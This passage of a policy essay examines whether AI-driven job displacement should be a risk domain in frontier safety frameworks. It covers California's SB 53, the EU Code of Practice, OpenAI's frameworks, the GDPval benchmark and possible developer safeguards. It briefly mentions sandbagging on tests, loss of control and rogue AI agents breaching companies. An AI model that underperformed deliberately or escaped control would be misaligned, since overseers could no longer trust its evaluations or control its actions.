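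Slowness alone is a poor reason to exclude job displacement. A better reason is that governments could still respond to it. If people lost control of advanced AI, they could also lose the means to repair the damage. After a wave of layoffs, a government can still collect taxes, pay benefits and pass laws. As long as those powers are enough to deal with the harm, displacement is a different kind of problem from the risks on the list.

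### California's single incident

California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. OpenAI uses nearly the same definition in its Frontier Governance Framework. These numbers look easy to reach. At $84,000 a worker, 12,000 layoffs would cost about $1 billion.

California's definition of catastrophic risk requires the harm to arise "from a single incident", and displacement hardly ever does. A loss of $300 billion would not count if it came from 100,000 employers' separate decisions. Even if one company dismissed 12,000 people on the same morning, the loss would fit the definition poorly, since the law counts property losses and future wages aren't property in the ordinary sense. A developer can still study how its models affect jobs, but it couldn't say that the definition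 required it to. To change that, legislators would have to rewrite the definition, because lowering the dollar threshold wouldn't be enough.

### The EU Code leaves the question open

European rules are looser, and both sides of the argument can cite them for support. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

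Economic disruption is not one of the four risks that every company that signs must assess. Appendix 1.4 lists those as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattack; and harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what people believe or do.

Companies must also search for other risks. They begin by listing systemic risks that their model might pose, based on the five broad types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix gives examples for companies to draw on, including economic security. Heavy job losses threaten economic security on any ordinary understanding of the term. A company that never considered them would struggle to claim that it had searched properly.

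The company can consider a risk without having to treat it as systemic. It makes that decision using Appendix 1.2, which separates essential characteristics from contributing ones. A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, and mass displacement would. The impact must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which here would run from the developer to the firms that build products on the model to the employers who buy them. The many steps between a model and a layoff help to satisfy this condition, though they also make it harder to assign blame.

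The remaining essential characteristic is the hardest to meet. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If an employer can replace its call center with a cheap two-year-old model, the risk isn't specific to the frontier. The fall in freelance writing and coding jobs that Demirci and colleagues measured followed the release of the original ChatGPT, which is now very far from the frontier. A model that could replace an engineer or a financial analyst for weeks at a time would be a better candidate. Even then, the risk might lose its systemic status as older and cheaper models caught up, although more people would be losing their jobs by that time. This strange result follows from a law designed to regulate only the most advanced models.

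Appendix 1.2 lists speed and irreversibility only as contributing characteristics, which make a risk look more systemic but are not required. The same is true of the other four: the risk grows with a model's capabilities, grows with its reach, sets off further risks, or allows a few actors to cause disproportionate harm. The EU's standard for irreversibility is also less strict than OpenAI's. It covers lasting changes that take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate", and two decades of reduced earnings might well qualify.

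So displacement's main weakness under OpenAI's framework is not decisive in Europe. The Code also makes measurement less of a problem. Companies normally have to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, but for risks outside the compulsory four they may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. They can draw on market analyses, forecasts and monitoring after release. Under the Code's recital on precaution, they should also consider current adoption rates when identifying risks. Such evidence is far better suited to assessing labor markets than test scores are.

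A company that decided displacement was a systemic risk of its model would have to write scenarios, evaluate the model, estimate the harm's probability and severity, and hold the model back until it judged the risk acceptable. But the company makes that initial decision itself, which may explain why no such assessment has appeared. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its public summary of how it follows the Code, covers only the four compulsory risks.

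### How persuasion left the list and came back

Persuasion shows what can happen when a developer's criteria and public rules disagree. OpenAI's original framework of late 2023 tracked persuasion, the danger that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale. In April 2025 the company introduced its five criteria and removed persuasion. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead address the danger through restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of misuse such as influence operations, and the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

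Thirteen months later, on May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the new legal requirements in California and Europe. One of its four categories is harmful manipulation, which brings persuasion back under another name. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework, and the EU Code makes manipulation a compulsory category, so the Code is almost certainly the reason for its return. The Preparedness Framework did not change, so OpenAI's list for regulators is now longer than the one it keeps for its own purposes.

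Supporters of an economic domain can take some encouragement from the case of persuasion, which shows that a regulator can overrule a company's decision about where a risk belongs. Persuasion has a good deal in common with displacement. Both work through very large numbers of ordinary interactions, and OpenAI prefers remedies outside its framework for both. Its public policy agenda, published in June (OpenAI, 2026), lists "Workforce and economic transition" under AI resilience rather than safety.

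The Code put manipulation back on the list of risks, but OpenAI has published no threshold for it that could stop a release. For each of cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI describes three tiers of risk and gives examples. It gives no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks, but is still at an early stage of doing so for manipulation. It also argues that monitoring after release addresses many manipulation risks better than evaluating a model beforehand. The full version that OpenAI gives to European regulators may contain more.

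An economic domain added in the same way as manipulation would probably start out in the same condition, and the case for it would be weaker. Manipulation involves deceiving or exploiting somebody, which almost everyone agrees is wrong, and a model can refuse to take part. There is no such agreement that an employer does wrong by buying a cheaper service.

### Who wrote the criteria

Supporters of including economic disruption can also reject the tests themselves. Most of the criteria were written by companies with an interest in keeping their main source of revenue off the list of risk domains, and a danger can still be important if it fails a test designed by the people creating it.

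The company lists are not independent of one another. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's earlier framework partly informed its criteria, which is presumably why both companies use the phrase "instantaneous or irremediable". Both also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose report surveys its own members' practices. Agreement among the two companies and the Forum is therefore weak evidence that their criteria are correct. The public rules had different drafters, and they differ on whether a risk must strike suddenly. California requires a single incident, while the EU counts speed toward including a risk but does not require it.

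The Frontier Model Forum describes frameworks as "especially valuable" for risks with the four features, which is a claim about where one tool works best, not about everything society should assess. It recommends using the features to analyze newly identified risks, and it says that decisions about acceptable tradeoffs between risk and benefit require "inclusive public discourse". Arguing that nobody should assess displacement because it fails the criteria therefore goes further than the Forum does.

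Still, a rule can have a good rationale whoever wrote it. Holding back a useful model means losing its benefits, so it makes most sense when waiting to see what happens would be worse. If a harm is slow and reparable, a government can let the technology spread, watch the results and step in when necessary. This reasoning assumes that someone is watching and is willing to step in. Where governments collect poor data on displacement or don't help displaced workers, that assumption is false and the case for assessing the harm in advance is stronger.

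The requirement for measurement is also justified regardless of who wrote the tests. Without a reliable measure, a threshold for displacement would mean whatever the person applying it wanted, and workers have as much reason as developers to object to that.

Apart from its four features, the Forum notes that governments in different countries generally acknowledge the risks that frameworks cover, and that international laws and norms already apply to some of them. Culture may affect how people see other AI risks. Plenty of voters would welcome cheap legal advice even if lawyers suffered, but there is no similar support for easier access to nerve gas. This difference is another reason to let legislatures decide how much displacement is acceptable.

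The criteria therefore make a much stronger case against a threshold that would stop a release than against doing any work on displacement. OpenAI's framework already has "Research Categories" for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. These currently include sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) and the ability to help with nuclear or radiological weapons. For each one, OpenAI undertakes to develop threat models, improve measurement and share summaries of its findings where feasible. Adding displacement would commit the company to finding out whether a good test is possible, without requiring it to hold back any model in the meantime.

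## Can a developer reduce displacement without making the product less useful?

Opponents of an economic domain argue that even if a displacement test existed, a developer whose model crossed its threshold would have no suitable way to respond. Customers buy AI largely to do work they would otherwise pay a person to do, so on this view a safeguard against automation makes the product worse. A developer can train a model not to help with nerve gas and lose almost no sales, but if it trained the model not to do bookkeeping, it would have no bookkeeping product left.

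Developers describe their aims in similar terms. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes newer principles from the company's head, Sam Altman, that focus less on a future AGI and more on the present. But OpenAI still measures its models against paid work.

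### GDPval and the value of a task

The clearest example is the benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers the 44 mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the benchmark's 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert seven hours and produces something a client or manager would recognize, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

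For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with a human's without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models overused dashes and Grok, a rival model, occasionally referred to itself by name. The main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Because ties are included, a model exactly as good as the experts would score somewhat above 50%.

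The 2024 model GPT-4o scored 13.7% on GDPval, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original paper, scored 47.6%, and later results put the top model at roughly 74%. Newer models also take fewer turns. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for its predecessor and 60 for two Claude models.

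In GDPval, the model gets complete instructions and has to produce one finished product. The test leaves out work that depends on conversations between people, proprietary software or extensive tacit knowledge, such as a clerk phoning a supplier about a missing order. These results therefore don't mean that AI can do 74% of anybody's job.

Patwardhan and colleagues value a task by multiplying the hours it takes a person by the median wage in that occupation. On this measure, a task's value to the economy is what somebody is currently paid to do it.

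OpenAI presents the gains as good for the people in these jobs. Its chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, said in the interview Business Ghana carried that workers can offload some of their work and do "potentially higher value things". OpenAI's *Basis completes a tax workbook 2x faster with GPT-6 Astra* makes the same case for a company whose agents automate accountants' manual work to give them more time for strategy. That may well happen at many firms, but in both cases the employer decides what to do with the time the developer's product saves.

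Business customers seem to want the abilities that GDPval measures, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that business use of the company's most capable models grew faster where gains on the benchmark were larger. The correlation across 19 kinds of department was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). That accounts for about 12% of the variation, and with only 19 departments, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 15% of the time.

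### Why one high score is good news and another is a warning

OpenAI also compares its models with experts in biology, but there it treats a high score as a warning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes TroubleshootingBench, a test in which the model has to find the mistakes in 52 laboratory procedures that scientists wrote from their own unpublished work. Twelve experts with PhDs took the same test. OpenAI set its warning level at 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 48.4%.

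GDPval and TroubleshootingBench both measure whether a model can match a skilled professional. OpenAI treats beating the professional as progress on GDPval and as a sign of danger on TroubleshootingBench because it has different users in mind. A model that scores high on GDPval benefits ordinary paying customers who use it legally. Most people who want help with a failed laboratory procedure also have legal purposes, but the biology test exists because one of the very few who don't could kill thousands of people.

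A developer may advertise the same ability that it restricts as dangerous. Near the top of its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI advertises a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Further down, it explains that Astra has reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack and will refuse to write such attacks for ordinary users. Outside analysts value these abilities too. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose the fields where they expect frontier AI to be worth most, including cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement. They deliberately left out real estate and insurance.

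The objection to adding displacement to OpenAI's framework has to be that the same use of a product creates the value and causes the harm. Commercial value can't be the reason to leave displacement out, since every domain already in the framework has commercial value.

### Two firms with the same request

Suppose two firms each employ eight clerks to process invoices. Both give a model the same instructions to read the invoices, match them to purchase orders and prepare the payments. One firm wants to clear a backlog of 20,000 invoices, while the other plans to dismiss its clerks.

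Whether a refusal rule allows the model to help depends only on the request. If one firm wants to clear a backlog and another wants to replace its clerks, but their requests are identical, the rule has to give the same result for both. Helping lets the second firm replace its clerks, and refusing leaves the first with its backlog. Better training doesn't help, because the request doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two firms apart.

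The model could ask each firm what it intended, but the second firm could lie. Worse, the first firm could answer honestly and then change its mind. If the model cut the clerk's part to one minute of checking per invoice, eight clerks working eight hours a day could approve 3,840 invoices a day instead of 480. With 480 new ones still arriving each day, they would clear the backlog in six working days and then have enough work for only one clerk.

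In biology and cybersecurity too, legitimate and malicious users can make identical requests. A defender testing a company's software and a criminal planning to break into it may ask for exactly the same code. OpenAI blocks both and then makes exceptions. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), it concedes that the limits on Astra will prevent some legitimate security work. Opponents therefore need to show more than that a refusal rule would block innocent customers, because some existing rules already do and OpenAI accepts this.

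A developer can accept the loss of usefulness in cybersecurity because the blocked requests are a small part of what customers want. Astra can refuse to write attack code and still review contracts, build spreadsheets and check software for flaws. If a developer blocked invoice processing because someone might lose a job, the same reason would apply to the contracts, the spreadsheets and the software checks, and eventually to most of the 44 occupations in GDPval.

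### Refusal, monitoring and trusted access

OpenAI's safeguards against malicious users are refusal, monitoring and trusted access. All three rely on distinguishing harmful use from legitimate use.

Training a model to refuse requests can work well when their content is suspect. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests that attackers had disguised or reworded, up from 59% for the previous model. But a request to process invoices contains nothing suspect that developers could train a model to refuse, even if it displaces workers.

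Monitoring gives a developer more information, because it can follow an account over time. For example, *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, examines requests to Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating work to AI agents, and estimates how long each would have taken an experienced person. The share of individual users who delegated at least one task estimated at more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. Similar monitoring could reveal that one of the two firms kept sending invoices at full volume long after it should have cleared any backlog. But a growing firm would do the same, and the developer can't see either firm's payroll.

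A developer would find it awkward to enforce limits on displacement. When OpenAI's monitors find an attacker, the company can ban the account and call the police, but an employer that dismisses clerks with proper notice has broken no law and probably no term of its contract with the developer.

Trusted access is the most promising of the three, and opponents tend to give it too little attention. To limit cyberattacks, a developer checks who its customers are and gives the riskier abilities to those with a good reason to have them. To limit displacement, it could sell its most autonomous products only to employers that promise not to dismiss staff for, say, two years. Payroll records would show whether they kept the promise, so a developer could at least sometimes distinguish firms that keep their staff from firms that replace them.

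Even if customers promised not to lay off staff, they could still displace many workers. An employer could leave vacancies unfilled or end its contract with an outside bookkeeping company. It could also keep every clerk but use its lower costs to win customers from a competitor, causing layoffs there. The developer would also be asking customers for a costly commitment that other developers wouldn't ask for. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, still organizes its safeguards for released models around misuse and misalignment (a model acting against its instructions or its developer's intentions), and a lawful layoff involves neither.

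### Time saved and jobs lost

Opponents who argue that refusal can't help need another argument to show that no safeguard exists, because many measures don't depend on knowing what a customer intends. For example, a developer could require a person to approve every payment, whoever the customer is. OpenAI already lists human approval of an agent's actions as a possible safeguard, though its concern there is misaligned models.

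Approval does keep people involved. The number it keeps depends on how long the approval takes:

| Clerk's time per invoice | Time the product saves | Clerks needed for the same number of invoices | Growth in invoices needed to keep all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | None | 8 | None |
| 6 minutes | 25% | 6 | 33% |
| 4 minutes | 50% | 4 | 100% |
| 1 minute | 87.5% | 1 | 700% |

If the volume of work stays fixed, the share of time the product saves equals the share of clerks the firm no longer needs. A developer can save jobs by making approval slower, but only by removing an equal amount of the time savings the customer paid for. This is the best version of the product objection, and it applies to every measure that leaves more of the task to a person.

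A developer can sometimes reduce displacement without making the product less useful, provided that it can find more useful work for people to do with the product and the customer thinks that work is worth a wage. For example, if a tool that automates part of clerks' work also helps them catch duplicate bills or claim discounts that nobody previously had time to chase, the firm may want to keep the clerks. The product is then more useful and displaces fewer people.

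### Designs that assist workers

Most of the evidence on AI assistance, which developers often describe as the gentle alternative to automation, concerns time. Patwardhan and colleagues examined an arrangement in which an expert stays in charge, asking the model for a draft, trying again if it isn't good enough, and doing the job unaided if the model keeps failing. In the scenarios they analyzed, this could save time and money compared with an expert working alone. But their benchmark, GDPval, can't show whether employers would find new work for the hours saved, because it tests only tasks that people already do.

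A developer also has limited control over the products built with its technology. It can build an assistant for clerks, but if it sells access to the underlying model, another company can use it to build a product that needs no clerks. To prevent this, the developer would have to restrict the model itself, which would limit autonomous use for everyone.

To reduce displacement, a developer could cap the length of a task or the number of agents that one person can run, though nobody has shown that such caps save jobs. They would be easy to enforce within a single product, but they would restrict the fastest-growing part of the business. Johnston and colleagues report that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Customers who disliked a cap could buy more accounts or change suppliers.

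### Charging more

A developer could slow adoption by raising prices, without asking customers about their plans. Astra costs $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $50 per million output tokens. If processing an invoice takes 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, including checks, the model costs 30 cents. A clerk who costs the firm $30 an hour and takes eight minutes costs $4. The developer would have to raise its price more than thirteenfold to remove the employer's reason to switch, and the firm with the backlog would have stopped using the model long before then.

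A smaller increase could pay for compensation instead. Doubling the price to 60 cents per invoice would leave the model far cheaper than a clerk. A clerk who handles 60 invoices a day, 240 days a year, handles 14,400 in total, so the extra 30 cents would raise $4,320 a year for each clerk replaced. On Davis and von Wachter's lower estimate, a worker who loses a $60,000 job loses about $84,000 in later earnings, which the surcharge would take more than 19 years to cover.

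Competition makes even this unlikely. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* announced two cheaper models in the same month as Astra and promoted them for everyday work. A developer that doubled its price would lose invoice-processing work to a rival or to its own cheaper model. Only a government could impose the surcharge on every developer, as a tax.

### Releasing more slowly

The evidence for delay is better. Beraja and Zorzi's economic model, in which displaced workers can't borrow, suggests that slower automation would improve welfare. OpenAI delayed Astra by several weeks, which showed that a developer can hold back a valuable AI model.

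A delay of several weeks is long for a developer, but it gives a clerk almost no time to learn a new occupation. A useful delay would have to last many months, and it would end early if a rival released something similar. The gap between rivals is small. On AutomationBench, one of the tests of professional work in OpenAI's launch announcement, Astra scored 41.4% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. An employer that couldn't get Astra could have bought a model that scored about three-quarters as high.

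Rivals can undo cybersecurity safeguards too, but OpenAI's framework treats this as a reason to adjust safeguards rather than abandon them. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI may relax its own, but it must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

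Safeguards that only some developers adopt are more useful against attackers than against displacement. A criminal refused by one developer has to find another model, learn its weaknesses and risk exposure again, whereas an employer can simply buy from another developer.

### The Partnership on AI's guidelines

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, universities and civil society groups, has made the most developed proposal for developers. In its 2023 Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity, it asks developers to assess early and repeatedly how a system is likely to affect jobs, and to involve the workers concerned. It also asks them to build systems that complement workers instead of replacing them, especially in low-wage jobs.

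An assessment is cheap and doesn't make the product less useful, so competition gives a developer little reason to abandon it. An assessment of the invoice tool might show that most buyers are small firms whose owners do the paperwork themselves, or that most are large companies with hundreds of clerks, and those findings would call for quite different responses. The advice to build complements is harder to follow, for the same reasons as any other assistive design. The guidelines are voluntary and set no threshold that would delay a release, and nobody seems to have measured whether following them saves jobs.

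### A valuable capability that OpenAI already tracks

AI self-improvement is the hardest case for the product objection, because few abilities could be worth more to a company that builds AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that by September 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing three days' work for every day of work its human researchers did. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, describes the agents taking on complex tasks and speeding up experiments across the research teams.

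Refusal also cannot separate good use from bad, because a researcher who asks for a better training method is doing the job OpenAI hired them for. As with the invoices, the useful act is also the risky one. OpenAI still tracks the capability and has set thresholds for it.

At the "High" threshold, OpenAI's guidelines for biology and cyberattack call for security controls and safeguards against misuse. For self-improvement, they call only for security controls, which make the model harder to steal or tamper with. OpenAI says that reaching "High" is a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and that by then the company must have made significant progress on the research, operations and security it will need at "Critical". If a model reaches "Critical" in any of the three areas, OpenAI must halt development. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, includes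 a section on pacing self-improvement (Pachocki 2026), and Kahn reports that Pachocki hopes for a slowdown.

A threshold can therefore trigger preparation when refusal would be pointless. Some of the preparation in OpenAI's framework takes place outside the company. At "Critical" in biology, its guidelines include contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness, and at "High" in cybersecurity they include contributing to better policies for cyberdefense. A displacement threshold could similarly require the developer to give labor ministries several months' notice of which occupations are at risk.

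The parallel has limits. Security would do little for the clerks, because the employer replacing them bought the model legally. OpenAI uses its own agents for self-improvement, so it can stop them in the middle of a task, but it can't reverse a customer's decision about staff. A halt at "Critical" is also meant to prevent loss of control, which is harder to repair than lost income.

The counterexample nonetheless defeats the claim that a capability can't be a risk domain because it is too valuable or because a model can't sensibly refuse to use it. OpenAI wrote in the framework's change log that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". Displacement is an exception when a developer tries to reduce it by leaving more of each task to people, and in that case the product objection holds. A developer acting alone has no good way to make a widely sold model displace far fewer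 workers while saving customers just as much time on the same work. It can still find out which jobs are at risk and give notice before it sells the product, without making the product worse.

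## Would adding the domain weaken testing for catastrophes?

Opponents argue that adding economic disruption could dilute testing for catastrophes in three ways. Evaluators could have less time for domains such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, since even a displacement test that only produced a warning for labor ministries would take time to run. The executives and officials who act on test results could pay less attention to the most dangerous ones. And "unsafe" could come to mean so many things that a company would struggle to justify a halt. Hiring enough economists would protect the time for biology testing, but people could still stop taking the warnings seriously.

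### Why the lists are short

The case for a short list is that effort should match harm. The Frontier Model Forum points out that many developers already have policies for a broad range of AI risks, and that frameworks add scrutiny for the few that ordinary risk management might not handle. Ranking risks by severity and scale lets a company allocate resources according to each harm's likelihood and size. The nuclear and financial industries also reserve exceptional precautions for some of their risks. On this account, ordinary risk management still covers a risk that stays off the list.

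OpenAI ranks risks with a high bar for severity. When it dropped persuasion in 2025, it said its new framework had "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Fortune (2025) reported that the changes split safety experts, some of whom praised the clearer risk categories. The US government's list is even shorter. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the voluntary framework the White House completed in August 2026 is for testing how well models can hack.

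Limited resources don't determine which risks should be on the list, however. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, used the dilution argument against the catastrophic domains themselves in *EU AI Act* (2024), its comments on the first draft of the EU's Code of Practice. It complained that work on remote hazards would take resources from better-evidenced harms, such as outages caused by faulty AI-written code. Events have since weakened part of this complaint. Hugging Face called loss of control speculative in December 2024, but by the summer of 2026 rogue AI agents had breached real companies, as Stanciuc notes. The complaint still shows that scarcity is a reason to keep a list short, whatever is on it. To put biological weapons ahead of jobs, opponents need a separate argument that the harm from such weapons is worse or harder to repair.

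### Hours in the laboratory

Testing time has come under pressure. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays a Financial Times report that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. People involved said that tests had become less thorough and that they had too few resources. They attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. Such competition can cut testing time far more than one extra domain would. The trend has not been uniform, since OpenAI held Astra back for several weeks in 2026.

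How much an extra domain would weaken testing in the others depends on how much of the work requires specialists. The EU Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations and calls for teams with expertise in the risk, such as a PhD or three years' work in the field. Suppose that each of four domains takes 15 days of a specialist's time and 5 days from engineers who keep the test software running. A virologist can't forecast wages, so a fifth domain needs its own specialist. If the company hires one but no more engineers, the engineers must split their 20 days across five domains, which leaves 4 days for each. Each original domain then gets 19 days of work instead of 20, a loss of 5%. If the existing staff covered all five domains, the loss would be 20%.

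These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters that economists and biosecurity testers are different people. Companies already divide the work this way. OpenAI uses a virology test from the biosecurity group SecureBio and METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, and it lets organizations that test cybersecurity and biosafety use its models with and without safeguards. OpenAI also built GDPval, the benchmark of professional tasks, without having a displacement domain, so it has already paid for part of a displacement test.

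Budgets can grow too. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators. California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). That should bring more money into the field, but more employers will also compete for the same people.

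Governments have the most trouble hiring safety specialists. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter published a statement with the final text, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They wanted the European Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, and warned that very few world-class specialists are interested in government work. They also said that staff at the EU's AI Office were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of watching the frontier of AI development. An office that stretched could easily neglect slow technical work if ministers started asking about recent layoffs. The worry about staff time is therefore more convincing for public agencies than for companies.

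In February 2025 the UK government narrowed the remit of its AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute. It told the institute to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. If a broader remit weakens catastrophe testing, that testing should have improved after the change.

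Nobody seems to have published the information needed to check this: how many hours the institute spent on each domain before and after the change, and what its evaluators found. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) puts the institute's size at 250 employees, but that counts all staff, not just evaluators. When the government removed some subjects from the institute's remit, it also added a team on criminal misuse. The EU chapter praises the institute's success in hiring from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but credits headhunting, higher pay and fast recruitment, not the narrower remit.

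### Who gets the attention

Senior people's attention is harder to buy than evaluators' time. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes AI campaigners' disagreement about this. The commentator Anton Leicht worries that if the safety movement becomes an "omnicause" that takes up every complaint about AI, existential risk will drop out of whatever legislation passes. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that the constituencies that organize will shape the result. McCoy thinks a safety movement without allies will lose to the industry's money.

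Polling supports McCoy's argument. A 2025 survey by Seismic found that existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, whereas job loss ranks relatively high. In March 2026, a protest in San Francisco against the race to build more powerful AI drew at most a couple of hundred people. If voters see that a testing regime ignores what worries them, they may not defend it when companies try to weaken it.

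But the same survey supports Leicht. If voters put catastrophe last, and the sponsors of a bill covering both jobs and catastrophes have to cut something to pass it, the catastrophe tests are the obvious thing to cut. Neither side offers a measurement of what happens to one risk when campaigners add another. McCoy's argument is also about who belongs in a coalition, and one test doesn't have to cover all its members' concerns. A union could support weapons testing in return for help with a separate law on layoffs.

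A smaller dispute, on an online forum for AI alignment researchers, was about the researchers' own priorities. One writer argued in an essay that falling labor participation deserved as much attention as catastrophic risk. The writer estimated a 30 to 50% chance that advanced AI would push real unemployment to around 20% or more within 20 years, roughly ten times the chance of a major sudden catastrophe. The writer also compared a 50% chance of 50 million deaths in the near term with a 0.5% chance of 5 billion deaths later. Both equal 25 million expected deaths, so the writer thought the nearer danger deserved at least equal attention.

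One commenter rejected the whole approach, arguing that if AI makes the economy bigger, only bad politics can cause a problem, and that AI researchers have no special skill in fixing politics. The commenter concluded that it was a mistake to bundle political and economic problems into alignment. The author replied that connecting related ideas isn't necessarily harmful and that governance wasn't the essay's focus. The author also asked for objections to the essay's claims instead of its structure.

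The commenter was largely right about skills, since knowing how to detect deception in a model is little help in forecasting wages. But this weakens the concern about staff hours, because nobody gains by moving people to work they can't do. The commenter also didn't explain how bundling would do harm. The author didn't answer the point about skills, and the comparison of expected deaths leaves out what testing can achieve, which can differ greatly between two equally large dangers and justify very different amounts of testing. A test that leads a developer to withhold a model that could help make a pathogen may save lives directly, while a test showing that a model is good at bookkeeping saves nobody unless a government acts on it.

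### The dispute over Europe's third draft

Europe had a much larger argument about what belongs on a list of AI risks, but it concerned fundamental rights rather than jobs. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society contributed to the EU's Code of Practice. The first draft, in late 2024, named six systemic risks in the EU's sense, including large-scale discrimination. According to Torchio and Goodger, by the second draft the Code distinguished systemic risks from "additional risks for consideration".

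The third draft, in March 2025, cut the compulsory list to the present four and moved discrimination to an optional list. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, called the optional list "shockingly broad". The list included public health, privacy, child sexual abuse material, the environment and democratic processes. Its closest entry to economic disruption was the stability of the financial system, and it didn't mention jobs.

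The drafters acknowledged that the optional risks were serious but thought them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), quotes this explanation to rebut it. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that the drafters also wanted the companies that build products on a general-purpose model to answer for violations of rights, because the model's developer can't know everything those companies will do with it.

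The drafters also interpreted the AI Act as covering only risks from the most advanced capabilities. They wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks many companies already used, according to CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning*, a joint letter from rights groups and researchers.

The critics answered each reason. CDT argued that Europe's other laws leave gaps. The EU's rules for very large online platforms apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and most of the AI Act's rights protections apply to finished AI systems, not to the models inside them. A company that builds a product on a biased model may be unable to fix the bias, because it can't retrain the model and receives little information about the training data.

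CDT also disputed the claim that rights risks are unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models processed African-American English better but could show more prejudice against its speakers. The CDT letter's signatories added that companies' existing frameworks were a poor model for the Code because almost none seriously addressed human rights. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues noted that the AI Act's lead negotiators had also objected publicly, arguing that systemic risk can come from a model's wide use and not only from its unusual abilities.

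These critics attribute various reasons to the drafters, but none is that a rights test would take time from a weapons test. The closest is the wish for easy compliance, which assumes that each risk a company must assess adds to its burden. So the dispute is better evidence of how people choose a list of risks than of what happens to existing tests when the list grows.

The third draft casts doubt on the idea that a risk left off the list still gets ordinary treatment. CDT pointed out that the draft required outside assessors to examine only the risks the company itself had selected. If a company never selected discrimination, nobody else had to ask why, and the risk could go unassessed.

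The final text, published in July 2025, was a compromise that kept the four compulsory risks but told companies to search for others, considering fundamental rights and economic security, among other things. Gilbert + Tobin saw the Code as an attempt to "split the difference", and Torchio and Goodger found it acceptable, though they wanted a later revision to add discrimination. The compromise has not yet tested the dilution objection, since OpenAI's public summary shows no sign of a wider search drawing effort away from the compulsory four.

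The critics' best argument is weaker when applied to jobs. A developer may be the only party able to find and remove the data that makes a model discriminate, but a government can count layoffs without seeing inside a model, and labor law already applies to the employer who dismisses people, whichever model replaces them. The worry about gaps in the law applies better to jobs, because labor law deals mostly with one employer at a time, and legislators didn't write it with thousands of employers buying the same model in mind.

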